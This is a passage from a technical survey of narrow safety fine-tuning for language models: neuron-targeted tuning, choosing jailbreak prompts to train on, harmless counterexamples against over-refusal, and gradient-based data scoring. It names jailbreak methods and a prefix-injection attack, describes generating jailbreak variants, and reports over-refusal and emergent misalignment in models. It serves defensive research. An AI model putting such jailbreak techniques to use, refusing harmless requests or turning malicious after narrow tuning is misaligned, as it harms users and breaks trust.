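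In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the selector found 2,329 safety neurons. Each has 4,096 weights, so about 9.5 million weights are trained, or 0.1% of the model. The paper gives the share as 0.1% in one place and 0.5% in another; the Llama 3 count fits the lower figure. It also lists zero parameters for SN-Tune and 27.5 million for circuit breakers on the same model, but these figures count parameters added to the model, not those trained.

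The team tested three chat models with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after tuning.

| Attack | Vicuna, 13B | Llama 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 92 → 0 | 30 → 0 | 36 → 0 |
| GCG | 100 → 0 | 74 → 4 | 88 → 6 |
| AutoDAN | 93 → 3 | 82 → 0 | 91 → 4 |
| PAIR | 89 → 9 | 76 → 4 | 68 → 8 |
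| Average | 93.5 → 3.0 | 65.5 → 2.0 | 70.8 → 4.5 |

Circuit breakers reduced the averages to 5.3%, 3.0% and 10.0%. The two methods therefore performed similarly on Llama 3, and SN-Tune had a clearer lead on Mistral. PAIR was the hardest attack for both methods to stop on nearly every model.

These results are impressive for 50 examples, but Zhao and colleagues judged the answers by searching for keywords, which can count a harmful answer as safe if it opens with an apology. This problem is probably worse after SN-Tune, because the model learns the phrases that the search treats as signs of refusal from the training documents. SN-Tune did much worse in later tests with a different judge and different jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal.

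They did test general ability, which held steady or rose. Llama 3's score on the GSM8K maths problems went from 63.2 to 69.6, but training on fifty refusals is very unlikely to have improved its arithmetic. The unmodified Llama 3 had scored 75.9 in the same team's experiment on switching neurons off, so the test setup evidently affects the score more than the tuning did. Small gains or losses on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of a change in ability.

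SN-Tune also worked on base models. The average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 5.3% for Llama 2, from 100% to 13.5% for Llama 3 and from 100% to 13.8% for Mistral. Circuit breakers left all three at 87.5% or higher. The base models had complied with almost every attack before tuning, so the training must have built most of their refusal behaviour from scratch. That fits poorly with the idea that SN-Tune repairs an existing safety mechanism, and it leaves open whether tuning other neurons would have worked just as well.

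Safety improved quickly as the team increased the number of documents to about 40, while general ability hardly changed. After ten passes through the documents, however, the Llama 2 base model's attack success rate was zero and its general ability score fell from 29.8 to zero, as one would expect from a model that refuses every request. Higher learning rates had the same effect. The mask was in place throughout, so training a fraction of a percent of the model's weights was enough to eliminate its general ability.

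Three passes at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ left the model with a general ability score of only 6.8. This is hard to explain, because they should have moved the weights less in total than the single pass at $10^{-6}$, which did no harm. The recommended settings may therefore be more fragile than they look, and a developer who applies them to a new model would need to recheck general ability.

### TNT: more training on fewer weights

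Shi and colleagues' method, targeted neuron tuning (TNT), trains a smaller part of the model than Zhao and colleagues do, and for far longer. It uses 100 training examples for each attack and makes up to 12 passes through them at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times the SN-Tune rate. It updates the weights after every eight examples, or about 150 times over 12 passes. The team then keeps the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set, so the final model may have had fewer than 12 passes.

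TNT sets the number of neurons so that the number of trained parameters matches that of a LoRA correction of rank 2, 4 or 8. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rank-4 budget allows 416 neurons. Each has a value vector of 4,096 numbers, so TNT trains 1.7 million weights, less than a fifth of the number SN-Tune would train for its 2,329 neurons.

TNT makes a separate repaired model for each attack, so the average safe rate of over 99% for Llama 3 comes from four models, each trained on the kind of attack used to test it. A developer who wanted a single model to resist all four attacks would need to combine the training sets.

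TNT did not cause the kind of collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw after ten passes. Llama 3's average over five general benchmarks fell from 65.3 to between 62.6 and 64.1, depending on the attack. The drop was larger on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, where the score fell from 77.9 to between 69.7 and 72.9. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether TNT did less damage because it trains fewer weights, because it changes only what feed-forward neurons add and leaves attention alone, or because it starts from chat models.

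### NeST: one update for a group of neurons

Neurons that respond to the same prompts may need much the same correction. *NeST* exploits this by training one update for a whole group of them. The researchers start with the neurons that their probe has selected in a matrix and describe each by its activation profile, a list of its highest activation on each of the $N$ probing prompts:

$$a_i = \big(\tilde h_i(x_1), \ldots, \tilde h_i(x_N)\big).$$

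They group similar profiles with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each profile to the nearest cluster average, recomputes the averages and repeats. They choose the number of clusters by comparing neurons' distances to their own cluster with their distances to the next nearest one. If no division separates the neurons well enough, they put all the selected neurons in that matrix into a single cluster.

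Training then leaves each neuron's original column $w_i$ frozen and adds a vector $u$ that belongs to its cluster $c(i)$:

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)}.$$

Only the shared vectors train. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shared vector is the sum of the gradients that its neurons would have had separately:

$$\nabla_{u_c}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in c} \nabla_{w_i'}\mathcal{L}.$$

If two neurons in a cluster need opposite changes, their gradients cancel and neither is changed correctly. Sharing a vector across a cluster therefore makes sense only if neurons with similar activity also need similar changes. The researchers checked this in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and found that gradients within a cluster pointed in more similar directions than gradients from different clusters, which were often nearly unrelated. After training, the researchers permanently add each shared vector to the columns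 in its cluster, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

Clustering can greatly reduce the number of trained parameters. Suppose a matrix has an input width of 2,048 and the probe selects 150 neurons. Training them separately takes $150 \times 2{,}048 = 307{,}200$ parameters. If they fall into three clusters, training takes $3 \times 2{,}048 = 6{,}144$ parameters, a fiftieth as many.

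Giving each neuron its own cluster is equivalent to ordinary gradient masking, so the researchers could measure what is lost when neurons share a cluster. They trained ten text models for five passes over 20,000 examples, half of them harmless requests. Before training, jailbreaks succeeded 44.5% of the time on average.

| Sharing | Average attack success | Average trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
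| One cluster per layer | 1.5% | 0.3 million |
| Clusters by activation profile | 1.1% | 0.4 million |
| No sharing | 0.3% | 5.3 million |

Clustering neurons by activity gains little over grouping all of a layer's selected neurons together, and training every neuron separately is the safest option. The researchers suggest that separate updates can make training unstable, because three of the ten models did slightly worse with them. But the differences were 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, or one to four answers on a test of 1,000 prompts. The argument for shared updates is that they need fewer parameters, which matters much more if a provider has to store and distribute many repairs than if it repairs one model once.

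The number of neurons selected also affects how often attacks succeed. When the researchers lowered the probe's threshold from 3 standard deviations to 2, which selects more neurons, average attack success fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 4 increased attack success to 3.7%.

Even with so few trained parameters, the models lost some general ability. Their average score fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions. On GSM8K, it fell by less than one point.

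### Restricting a LoRA correction

LoRA normally changes a whole matrix, but a developer can mask it as well. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* describes how to do this for models that process images and text. Write the correction as $\Delta W = BA$, with each neuron as a row of $W$. The change to neuron $i$ is then

$$\Delta W_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}A_k,$$

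a mixture of the $r$ rows of $A$, with the proportions given by row $i$ of $B$. LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero. If the training program masks the gradient of $B$ in every unselected row, those rows stay at zero and the corresponding neurons do not change. The matrix $A$ trains freely, but it can affect the model only through the selected rows. The shared update in *NeST* is a special case in which each neuron takes exactly one of the shared vectors at full strength. Masked LoRA is more flexible because every neuron can mix them differently.

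The researchers applied rank-8 corrections to $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ in three models and trained for five passes at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-4}$. They tested on harmful requests in ten languages, separating those where the harm was mainly in the image from those where it was mainly in the text. The mask reduced the share of parameters updated from 0.11% to 0.03%. The general ability scores in the table come from MM-Vet, a set of questions about images, and MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages.

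| Model | Training | Attack success, image | Attack success, text | MM-Vet | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | None | 23.61% | 16.21% | 55.2 | 67.7 |
| | LoRA | 5.64% | 8.55% | 46.8 | 67.1 |
| | Masked LoRA | 4.21% | 7.15% | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA, 8B | None | 20.87% | 22.31% | 47.1 | 59.5 |
| | LoRA | 8.77% | 9.96% | 30.0 | 48.0 |
| | Masked LoRA | 6.07% | 4.45% | 51.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | None | 30.71% | 19.57% | 66.6 | 67.7 |
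| | LoRA | 7.22% | 6.88% | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| | Masked LoRA | 6.19% | 5.47% | 67.5 | 69.4 |

Ordinary LoRA produced most of the safety gain, and the mask added one to six percentage points. The mask mainly helped by preserving general ability in LLaVA and, on image questions, in Llama. Qwen lost no general ability under either method. The learning rate was high, so a lower rate might have preserved LLaVA's general ability without a mask.

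SAILS, Wang and colleagues' method, restricts the correction more loosely. The correction adds $B(Ax)$ to a layer's output, so it can change the output only along combinations of the columns of $B$. Ordinary LoRA learns useful directions during training, whereas SAILS starts $B$ at a scaled-down copy of the safety directions that the researchers built from sparse-autoencoder features. They insert rank-16 corrections at only four or five layers and train on 11,532 examples of safe behaviour, plus about a quarter as many ordinary instructions.

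On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, SAILS raised the safe rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 57.6% to 99.6%. Ordinary LoRA reached 92.4% and full fine-tuning 92.2%. The advantage also held against GCG attacks, which were outside the training data. They succeeded 13.1% of the time after SAILS and 20.3% after LoRA, so the model was still considerably vulnerable. SAILS and LoRA each trained 0.19% of the parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, SAILS raised the safe rate from 62.0% to 99.2%, compared with 92.0% for LoRA.

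The safety directions are only a starting point. $B$ continues to change during training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the directions shift, which makes the finished correction harder to interpret than the features it came from. They also tried to enforce the restriction by adding a penalty on the part of the hidden state that lies outside the safety directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sub} = \lVert P_{orth}\,h \rVert_2^2,$$

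where $P_{orth}$ removes everything along the safety directions. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, starting from the safety directions gave a safe rate of 96.8% without the penalty and 95.2% with it. The penalty alone gave 90.4%, and plain LoRA 87.6%. One likely problem is that the penalty applies to the whole hidden state and not just to the correction, so it also discourages the model from representing everything else it needs to know about a request.

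The large gain from the starting point is good evidence that initialisation matters, but weaker evidence that the safety content of the directions matters, because SAILS also starts with a $B$ whose columns are perpendicular and of a chosen size. A correction that started from random perpendicular directions of the same size would be a closer comparison than ordinary LoRA.

### Rescaling neurons without changing their weights

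NeuronTune, Pan and colleagues' own method, learns a single number for each selected neuron. The number $\theta_i$ multiplies the neuron's activation, so its contribution to the layer's output becomes

$$\theta_i m_i v_i.$$

A value above 1 amplifies the neuron and a value below 1 weakens it. The direction $v_i$ stays the same, so training can change how strongly a neuron does what it already does but cannot give it a new function. With 2,000 selected neurons, there are at most 2,000 numbers to learn, compared with 1.7 million in the TNT example.

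Pan and colleagues select one set of neurons for safe answers to jailbreaks and another for useful answers to ordinary questions, and they train both. They learn the scaling factors with a form of meta-learning, a family of methods that look for a starting point from which further training works well. In each round, they copy the current factors, improve the copy on one sample of safety and utility examples, and measure its loss on a separate sample:

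$$\mathcal{L}_{meta} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{S}(\Theta') + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{U}(\Theta').$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the improved copy, $S$ stands for safety and $U$ for utility, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Pan and colleagues then adjust the original factors to reduce this loss. A neuron in both sets stays in training, whereas some methods remove the utility neurons from the list. They expect the two aims to pull such a neuron's factor back towards 1.

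The refusal rate on SafeEdit's harmful prompts rose from 38.6% to 91.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 10.8% to 49.7% for Llama 3.1. It reached 53.1% and 65.0% for two Qwen 2.5 models that had started at about 15%. Refusals of harmless instructions stayed between 1% and 4%, but three of the four models still failed to refuse at least a third of the harmful prompts.

Selecting more safety neurons gives more protection but worsens responses to harmless instructions. With 1,000 utility neurons, raising the number of safety neurons in Llama 3.1 from 500 to 2,000 increased the refusal rate on SafeEdit from 43.4% to 86.6%. Refusals of harmless instructions also rose, from 3% to 9%, and the entropy of the answers to those instructions, a measure of how varied the text is, fell from 5.9 to 3.9 bits. Low entropy on harmless instructions suggests repetitive or uninformative answers, though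 on harmful prompts it could just mean that the refusals are similar. When Pan and colleagues removed the learned adjustment, the model refused 93.7% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. It would have ranked best on a test that counted only refusals, but its entropy on the harmless instructions fell to 2.1 bits.

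## How failure prompts are chosen and answered

Once a developer has restricted which weights the update can change, how those weights change depends on the training examples. Each example is a prompt that the developer pairs with an answer. An automated attack can find thousands of failure prompts, many of them nearly identical, so a developer who plans to train on 50 or 100 examples has to choose which prompts to use.

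### What makes a prompt worth training on

The obvious criterion is that the attack worked. If the model already refuses a prompt, the loss on the refusal is low and training changes little. But a model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, therefore sampled 64 answers to each prompt and had three classifiers vote on every answer. A prompt's harmful rate is

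$$hr(p) = \frac{\text{answers that at least two classifiers call harmful}}{64}.$$

Researchers took 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of direct and disguised requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of them and always did to only five. About half of the remaining 2,388 drew harmful answers less than 10% of the time. A developer who tried each prompt once would have missed most of these prompts.

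A probe gives a different kind of information. Its decision boundary is the set of hidden states $h$ to which it assigns a 50% probability of harm, and the signed distance from that boundary is

$$d(h) = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Positive distances are on the harmful side of the boundary. If a successful attack's prompt lies far on the harmless side, the disguise probably hid the harm from that layer. If it lies far on the harmful side, information about the harm was present there and the model complied anyway. Prompts near the boundary are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues plot this distance on the horizontal axis of one display, where the boundary is a vertical line and users can pick out ambiguous prompts by eye.

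Zhang and colleagues' probes were 76% accurate in the weakest early layer and 93% at best, so a prompt on the wrong side of a probe's boundary may reflect an error by the probe rather than the model. Distances to the boundary also can't be compared across layers, because the hidden states differ in scale.

Neuron-targeted tuning adds a criterion of its own, since a prompt can train a neuron only if it activates it. When the developer trains value vectors, the gradient for neuron $i$ is

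$$\nabla_{v_i}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\nabla_{y_t}\mathcal{L},$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the layer's output there. If the activation is close to zero throughout the prompt and the answer, the example leaves $v_i$ almost unchanged, however badly the model failed on it. Researchers can extend this idea to score whole datasets by their gradients or activations.

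All these criteria judge prompts one at a time, so they can repeatedly select the same kind of failure. Coverage means choosing prompts that represent different kinds of failure. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes one way to do this when building safety tests. The algorithm goes through a list of harmful goals and, for each goal, takes the unused prompt that has jailbroken the most models. The researchers accept that the selected prompts may be less effective as a result, because taking the most effective prompts overall could leave out some goals. They wanted a test that separates safer models from less safe ones, but leaving a goal out of a training set creates a similar gap.

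### A six-prompt example

Suppose a model has complied with six harmful prompts. For simplicity, let the hidden state have only two coordinates, and let the probe have $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, so $\lVert w \rVert = 5$. Prompt A has hidden state $(-2, -1)$, so its signed distance from the probe's decision boundary is $(3 \times (-2) + 4 \times (-1) - 5)/5 = -3.0$.

| Prompt | Disguise | Hidden state | Signed distance |
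|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heist story | (−2.0, −1.0) | −3.0 |
| B | Same story, new names | (−2.1, −0.8) | −2.9 |
| C | Same story, new city | (−1.8, −0.9) | −2.8 |
| D | Translation into Chinese | (1.8, −2.1) | −1.6 |
| E | Same translation, reworded | (2.0, −2.0) | −1.4 |
| F | Comment in computer code | (−3.0, 3.0) | −0.4 |

All six prompts lie on the harmless side of the boundary. A developer who takes the three farthest from it gets A, B and C, which are three versions of the same story. The hidden states form three clusters, with A, B and C in the first, D and E in the second, and F alone in the third. Taking the prompt farthest from the boundary in each cluster gives A, D and F, which are a story, a translation and a piece of code.

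The distance doesn't capture this because it measures position in only one direction, so prompts with similar distances can differ greatly in every other direction. A weakness of clustering is that a group of one gets as much attention as a group of a thousand. F might be the first sign of a new attack or an answer that the safety classifier misjudged, so it is worth checking by hand.

### Hard prompts against random ones

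Choosing prompts carefully takes effort, but few experiments have tested whether it works better than choosing the same number at random. Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They kept only prompts with a harmful rate above 0 and below 100%, then trained one model on the hardest half and another on a random half. Each prompt had the same target answer in both sets. They repeated the experiment with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, such as innocent requests inside role-play. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak and the share of these harmless prompts that each model refused.

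| Training prompts | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without harmless look-alikes in the training set, the choice between hard and random prompts hardly mattered, because both pushed attack success close to zero. With look-alikes, the hard prompts lowered attack success by about three points more than the random ones, but they also made the models refuse harmless look-alikes 14 to 19 points more often. Gupta and colleagues conclude that hard prompts shift the balance towards safety rather than being better overall.

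The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the safety gain is just extra caution. The random half gives two results for each model, one with look-alikes and one without. A straight line between them predicts an attack success rate of about 6.0% (8B) or 4.7% (3B) for a model that refuses as many look-alikes as the hard-prompt model. The hard-prompt models' actual rates were 5.1% and 3.4%. By this estimate, more than half of their advantage comes from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, and about one percentage point remains. A difference that small could easily disappear in a second training run, and the paper lists only one random seed.

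Even the random half contained only prompts that had succeeded against the model at least once, so the experiment does not show what happens when developers train on prompts that never succeed. It also used LoRA and scored prompts by the model's answers, not its internals. Evidence for internal scores is weaker on this point. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to select 700 of about 40,000 examples for training two reasoning models. Training on the selected examples cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 19% in one model and 38% in the other to 6% in both. Training on the full set cut it to between 1% and 2%, but the published comparison does not include training on 700 random examples.

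### Jailbreaks or direct requests

Developers also have to decide whether to train on disguised requests. Shi and colleagues did, using 100 examples for each of four attacks. For two of the attacks, they put harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard list, into jailbreak templates. They chose attack methods that had worked on the models but did not describe checking whether each prompt succeeded. Before the repair, the Gemma model already gave safe answers to 74% of the DeepInception test prompts, so it probably would have answered many of the DeepInception training prompts safely too. Zhang and colleagues trained only on jailbreaks that had succeeded.

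One of Shi and colleagues' attacks adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely! Here's". In the normal chat format, it succeeded less than 3% of the time on Gemma and less than 1% on Llama 2, so the team removed the chat format during both training and testing. The resulting repair covers a weakness that ordinary users of a chat service would rarely reach.

*NeST*, by contrast, takes its harmful training prompts from the direct requests in WildJailbreak and leaves out the disguised versions. The researchers add an equal number of harmless prompts from Natural Reasoning, for 20,000 examples in total, and set aside 5% of them for validation.

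These policies make different assumptions about generalisation. Training on jailbreaks assumes that a model trained to refuse 100 disguised requests will learn to recognise the harm in them. But if every training prompt with a nested story gets a refusal, the model can also reduce the loss by refusing all nested stories. Training on direct requests avoids that shortcut because the prompts contain no disguise. It assumes that the model already recognises harm in disguised requests and needs only a stronger tendency to refuse. This should work for prompts whose hidden states lie on the harmful side of the boundary, but less well when the disguise keeps the model from recognising the harm.

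*NeST*'s 1.1% average attack success on disguised requests supports its assumption. Full fine-tuning on the same examples reached 1.0%, so the low rate may be due largely to the data. However, *NeST* needs 200 times as many examples as Shi and colleagues use for an attack, and half of its examples are harmless. The two policies have not been compared using the same model, neurons and number of examples.

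### What the model learns to answer

The target answer matters because the model trains on every token of it. Zhang and colleagues use fixed templates, such as "I cannot provide guidance on", and fill in the name of the harm category. These templates take little effort to write and keep the answers consistent. But most of the tokens are the same in every example, so the model can greatly lower its loss by learning a few stock phrases.

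Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write a separate answer to each harmful request, apologising and then explaining why it could not help. Training on the explanation encourages the fine-tuned model to represent what is wrong with the particular request. It also trains the model to continue refusing after the apology, which some jailbroken models fail to do.

The training answers to the Chinese prompts were in Chinese. This could be a simpler explanation for the repaired Llama models' switch to Chinese than the language neurons the team suspected. It cannot be the whole explanation, because LoRA corrections trained on the same answers were less effective in Llama 3. The safe rate on these prompts stayed at 0% with a rank-2 correction and rose to 70% at rank 4, while neuron tuning with as few parameters as the rank-2 correction reached 100%.

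For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues train the model on one of its own 64 answers, picked at random from those the classifiers did not flag as harmful. The model already gives such an answer some probability, so training has less to change. However, a "safe" answer may not be a refusal, and could be a vague reply that happens to contain nothing dangerous. The method also drops prompts with no safe answer, although these are the failures that most need repair. There were only five for the 8B model, but a weaker model or a stronger attack would produce more.

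The position of the refusal in the training answer also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) warns that a model trained to refuse in its first words may refuse harmless requests because it does so before it has enough information. One alternative is to put a short agreeable opening before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply.

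### Harmless counterexamples

The jailbreaks in the training set caused most of the over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. When the team trained on ordinary harmless prompts instead, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose by only 3 to 10 points.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the harmless parts of a harmful request. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains a polite opening and a harmless activity, making a video. Training a model to refuse this request can teach it to associate the whole request with refusal, including the harmless parts, which the team calls refusal triggers.

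The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each training prompt. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. After training on harmful prompts alone, a version of Llama 3 without its original safety training refused all of these harmless rewrites, up from 4%. Even when harmless examples carried most of the weight in the loss, it refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the rewrites to resemble the harmful prompts less, refusals fell to 45%.

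The team then paired 248 of the rewrites with helpful answers and compared training on them with training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. Averaged over five harmless test sets, the Llama model refused 29% of requests after training on the rewrites and 90% after training on Alpaca. Attacks succeeded more often with the rewrites, at 4.4% compared with 0.5% for Alpaca. A Qwen 2.5 model showed the same pattern, refusing 28% of requests with the rewrites and 67% with Alpaca, while attack success was 3.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

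A few relevant counterexamples worked better than many general ones, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. After the Alpaca training, the Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems, which suggests that the training data had a poor balance of refusals and helpful answers as well as the wrong kind of harmless prompt. Even with the rewrites, the refusal rate stayed far above the 7% measured before any safety training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword throughout.

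Developers can also look for counterexamples inside the model. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety Decision Boundary*, begin with harmful prompts and have a language model write up to five harmless versions of each. They collect harmless prompts that several models refuse, and compute the direction $v$ from the average hidden state of harmful prompts to the average for these refused ones. A candidate $\tau$, written from harmful prompt $s$, then gets the score

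$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau) = \frac{(z_\tau - z_s)\cdot v}{\lVert z_\tau - z_s \rVert},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state after reduction to a few dimensions and $v$ has length 1. The score is highest when the rewriting moved the prompt straight towards the region of harmless but refused prompts. Because the formula divides by the length of the move, it ignores how far the prompt went. A candidate that moved only slightly in the right direction might still be harmful, so the team runs a separate moderation step to remove such prompts.

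A low refusal rate on harmless prompts means little if those prompts are easy. *NeST* reports a refusal rate of 0.9% on 500 harmless prompts, but these come from Natural Reasoning, as do its harmless training examples. Shi and colleagues trained without harmless examples, and Llama 3's refusal rate on 100 harmless queries rose from 0% to 8.25%. They did not put harmless requests into the jailbreak templates, which would have tested whether the model had learned to refuse the templates themselves.

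### Turning a few failures into many

A developer may have seen a new attack only once, but Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* that one example can be enough to start generating similar ones. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model an observed jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write a jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful goal. They did this 1,000 times for each of six strategies.

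The team used these variants to train a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chat model. Average attack success fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. The team repeated the observed jailbreaks in the no-variant training set to make it equally large, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

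The result may not carry over fully to a chat model fine-tuned on refusals. Peng and colleagues could adjust the classifier's threshold afterwards to keep its refusal rate on harmless prompts unchanged. A chat model has no such threshold, so training it to refuse 1,000 prompts in one style could teach it to refuse prompts because of their style.

Later work has tried to make the variants more diverse. *MOCHA* (2025), which concerns requests for malicious code, gives the rewriting model five randomly chosen strategies from a longer list for each original prompt and asks for up to three variants. This produced 5,430 prompts. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) trains the rewriter itself, first to hide harmful instructions in harmless-looking scenarios. It then trains a series of further versions, with constraints designed to spread the new prompts over more of the space of hidden states. This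 applies the idea of coverage to writing prompts as well as choosing them.

Rewriting can also spoil an example. If the rewrite drops the harmful request, a refusal becomes the wrong answer and the example teaches over-refusal. If the rewrite keeps the request but the model already refuses it, the example is correct but teaches little. Developers can catch both problems by running each variant on the model before training and checking the request as well as the answer.

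## How training examples are scored by their effect inside the model

A developer with thousands of candidate examples can also choose among them by estimating how training on each one would change the model. These estimates use gradients or activations and apply to a whole example, meaning the prompt together with its answer. The developer can then keep the examples expected to strengthen refusal or drop those expected to weaken it, though most experiments have tested dropping examples.

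Many of these studies examine emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test because researchers can produce it at will and then look for the training examples responsible. The results may not fully carry over to jailbreaks, however, because a jailbreak exploits a weakness the model already had, whereas this fault is newly introduced by fine-tuning.

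### What a gradient predicts

Suppose the developer wants the model to refuse a target jailbreak $q$. Let $\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)$ be the loss on the desired refusal when the model has weights $\theta$. One training step on a candidate example $z$ changes the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on the target changes by its gradient times the change in the weights:

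$$\mathcal{L}(q,\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(q,\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = \mathcal{L}(q,\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

Training on $z$ makes the refusal more likely if the dot product of the two gradients is positive and less likely if it is negative, even when $z$ looks harmless.

For example, take a model with only two weights, and let the target's gradient be $(2, 1)$. The table shows three candidates.

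| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal of a fraud request | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| B: long, obliging answer to a harmless request | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.60 |
| C: garbled text | (10, −10) | 10 | 0.32 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the loss on the target by about 0.3 and a step on B raises it by about 0.15. C has the highest dot product, but only because its gradient is so long. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, ranks A first.

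*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, tested how well they find toxic and biased training examples. Methods based on cosine similarity consistently did better than those based on dot products, including some that use much more elaborate mathematics.

### Influence functions and their successors

The dot product describes a single step. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if the developer gave one example slightly more weight and trained the model again to completion. The effect on a behaviour $\phi$ is

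$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_z} = -\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $w_z$ is the weight given to example $z$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place in each direction. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the dot product with a minus sign.

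In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples. The method was hard to apply to large language models because it uses the Hessian, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has weights. Grosse and colleagues applied it to these models in 2023 using an approximation called EK-FAC. A 2024 method called LESS chooses training data for a particular task by applying similar ideas to models fine-tuned with LoRA.

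He and colleagues adapted LESS the same year to find harmless examples that weaken safety. Their method computes a gradient for each example from its instruction and the first ten tokens of its answer. The example's score is this gradient's similarity to those of unsafe reference examples, minus its similarity to those of safe ones. They found that ordinary instruction data contains harmless examples that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

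In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores could rank examples that all looked equally bad. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then sampled ten answers from the trained model to each of 44 unrelated questions, and another model scored the answers for alignment with human values. To get the gradient of the behaviour, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. This isolates the difference between good and bad answers and removes what they share, such as being in English.

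After training on all the bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples and retraining hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so a developer can probably do without the Hessian.

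The scores rank examples well, but filtering by them did not prevent misalignment, because the remaining four fifths of the bad advice were enough to cause it. Even when Paulo and colleagues trained on only the 5% of examples with the lowest scores, about 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with up to 60% for the 5% with the highest scores. Part of this difference probably reflects how well each set teaches the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice itself, from about 95% to just under 80%.

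Scores from one model do not reliably predict scores from another. When Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores was generally less effective than filtering by its own. A developer would therefore need to score the data again for each model.

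### Persona vectors

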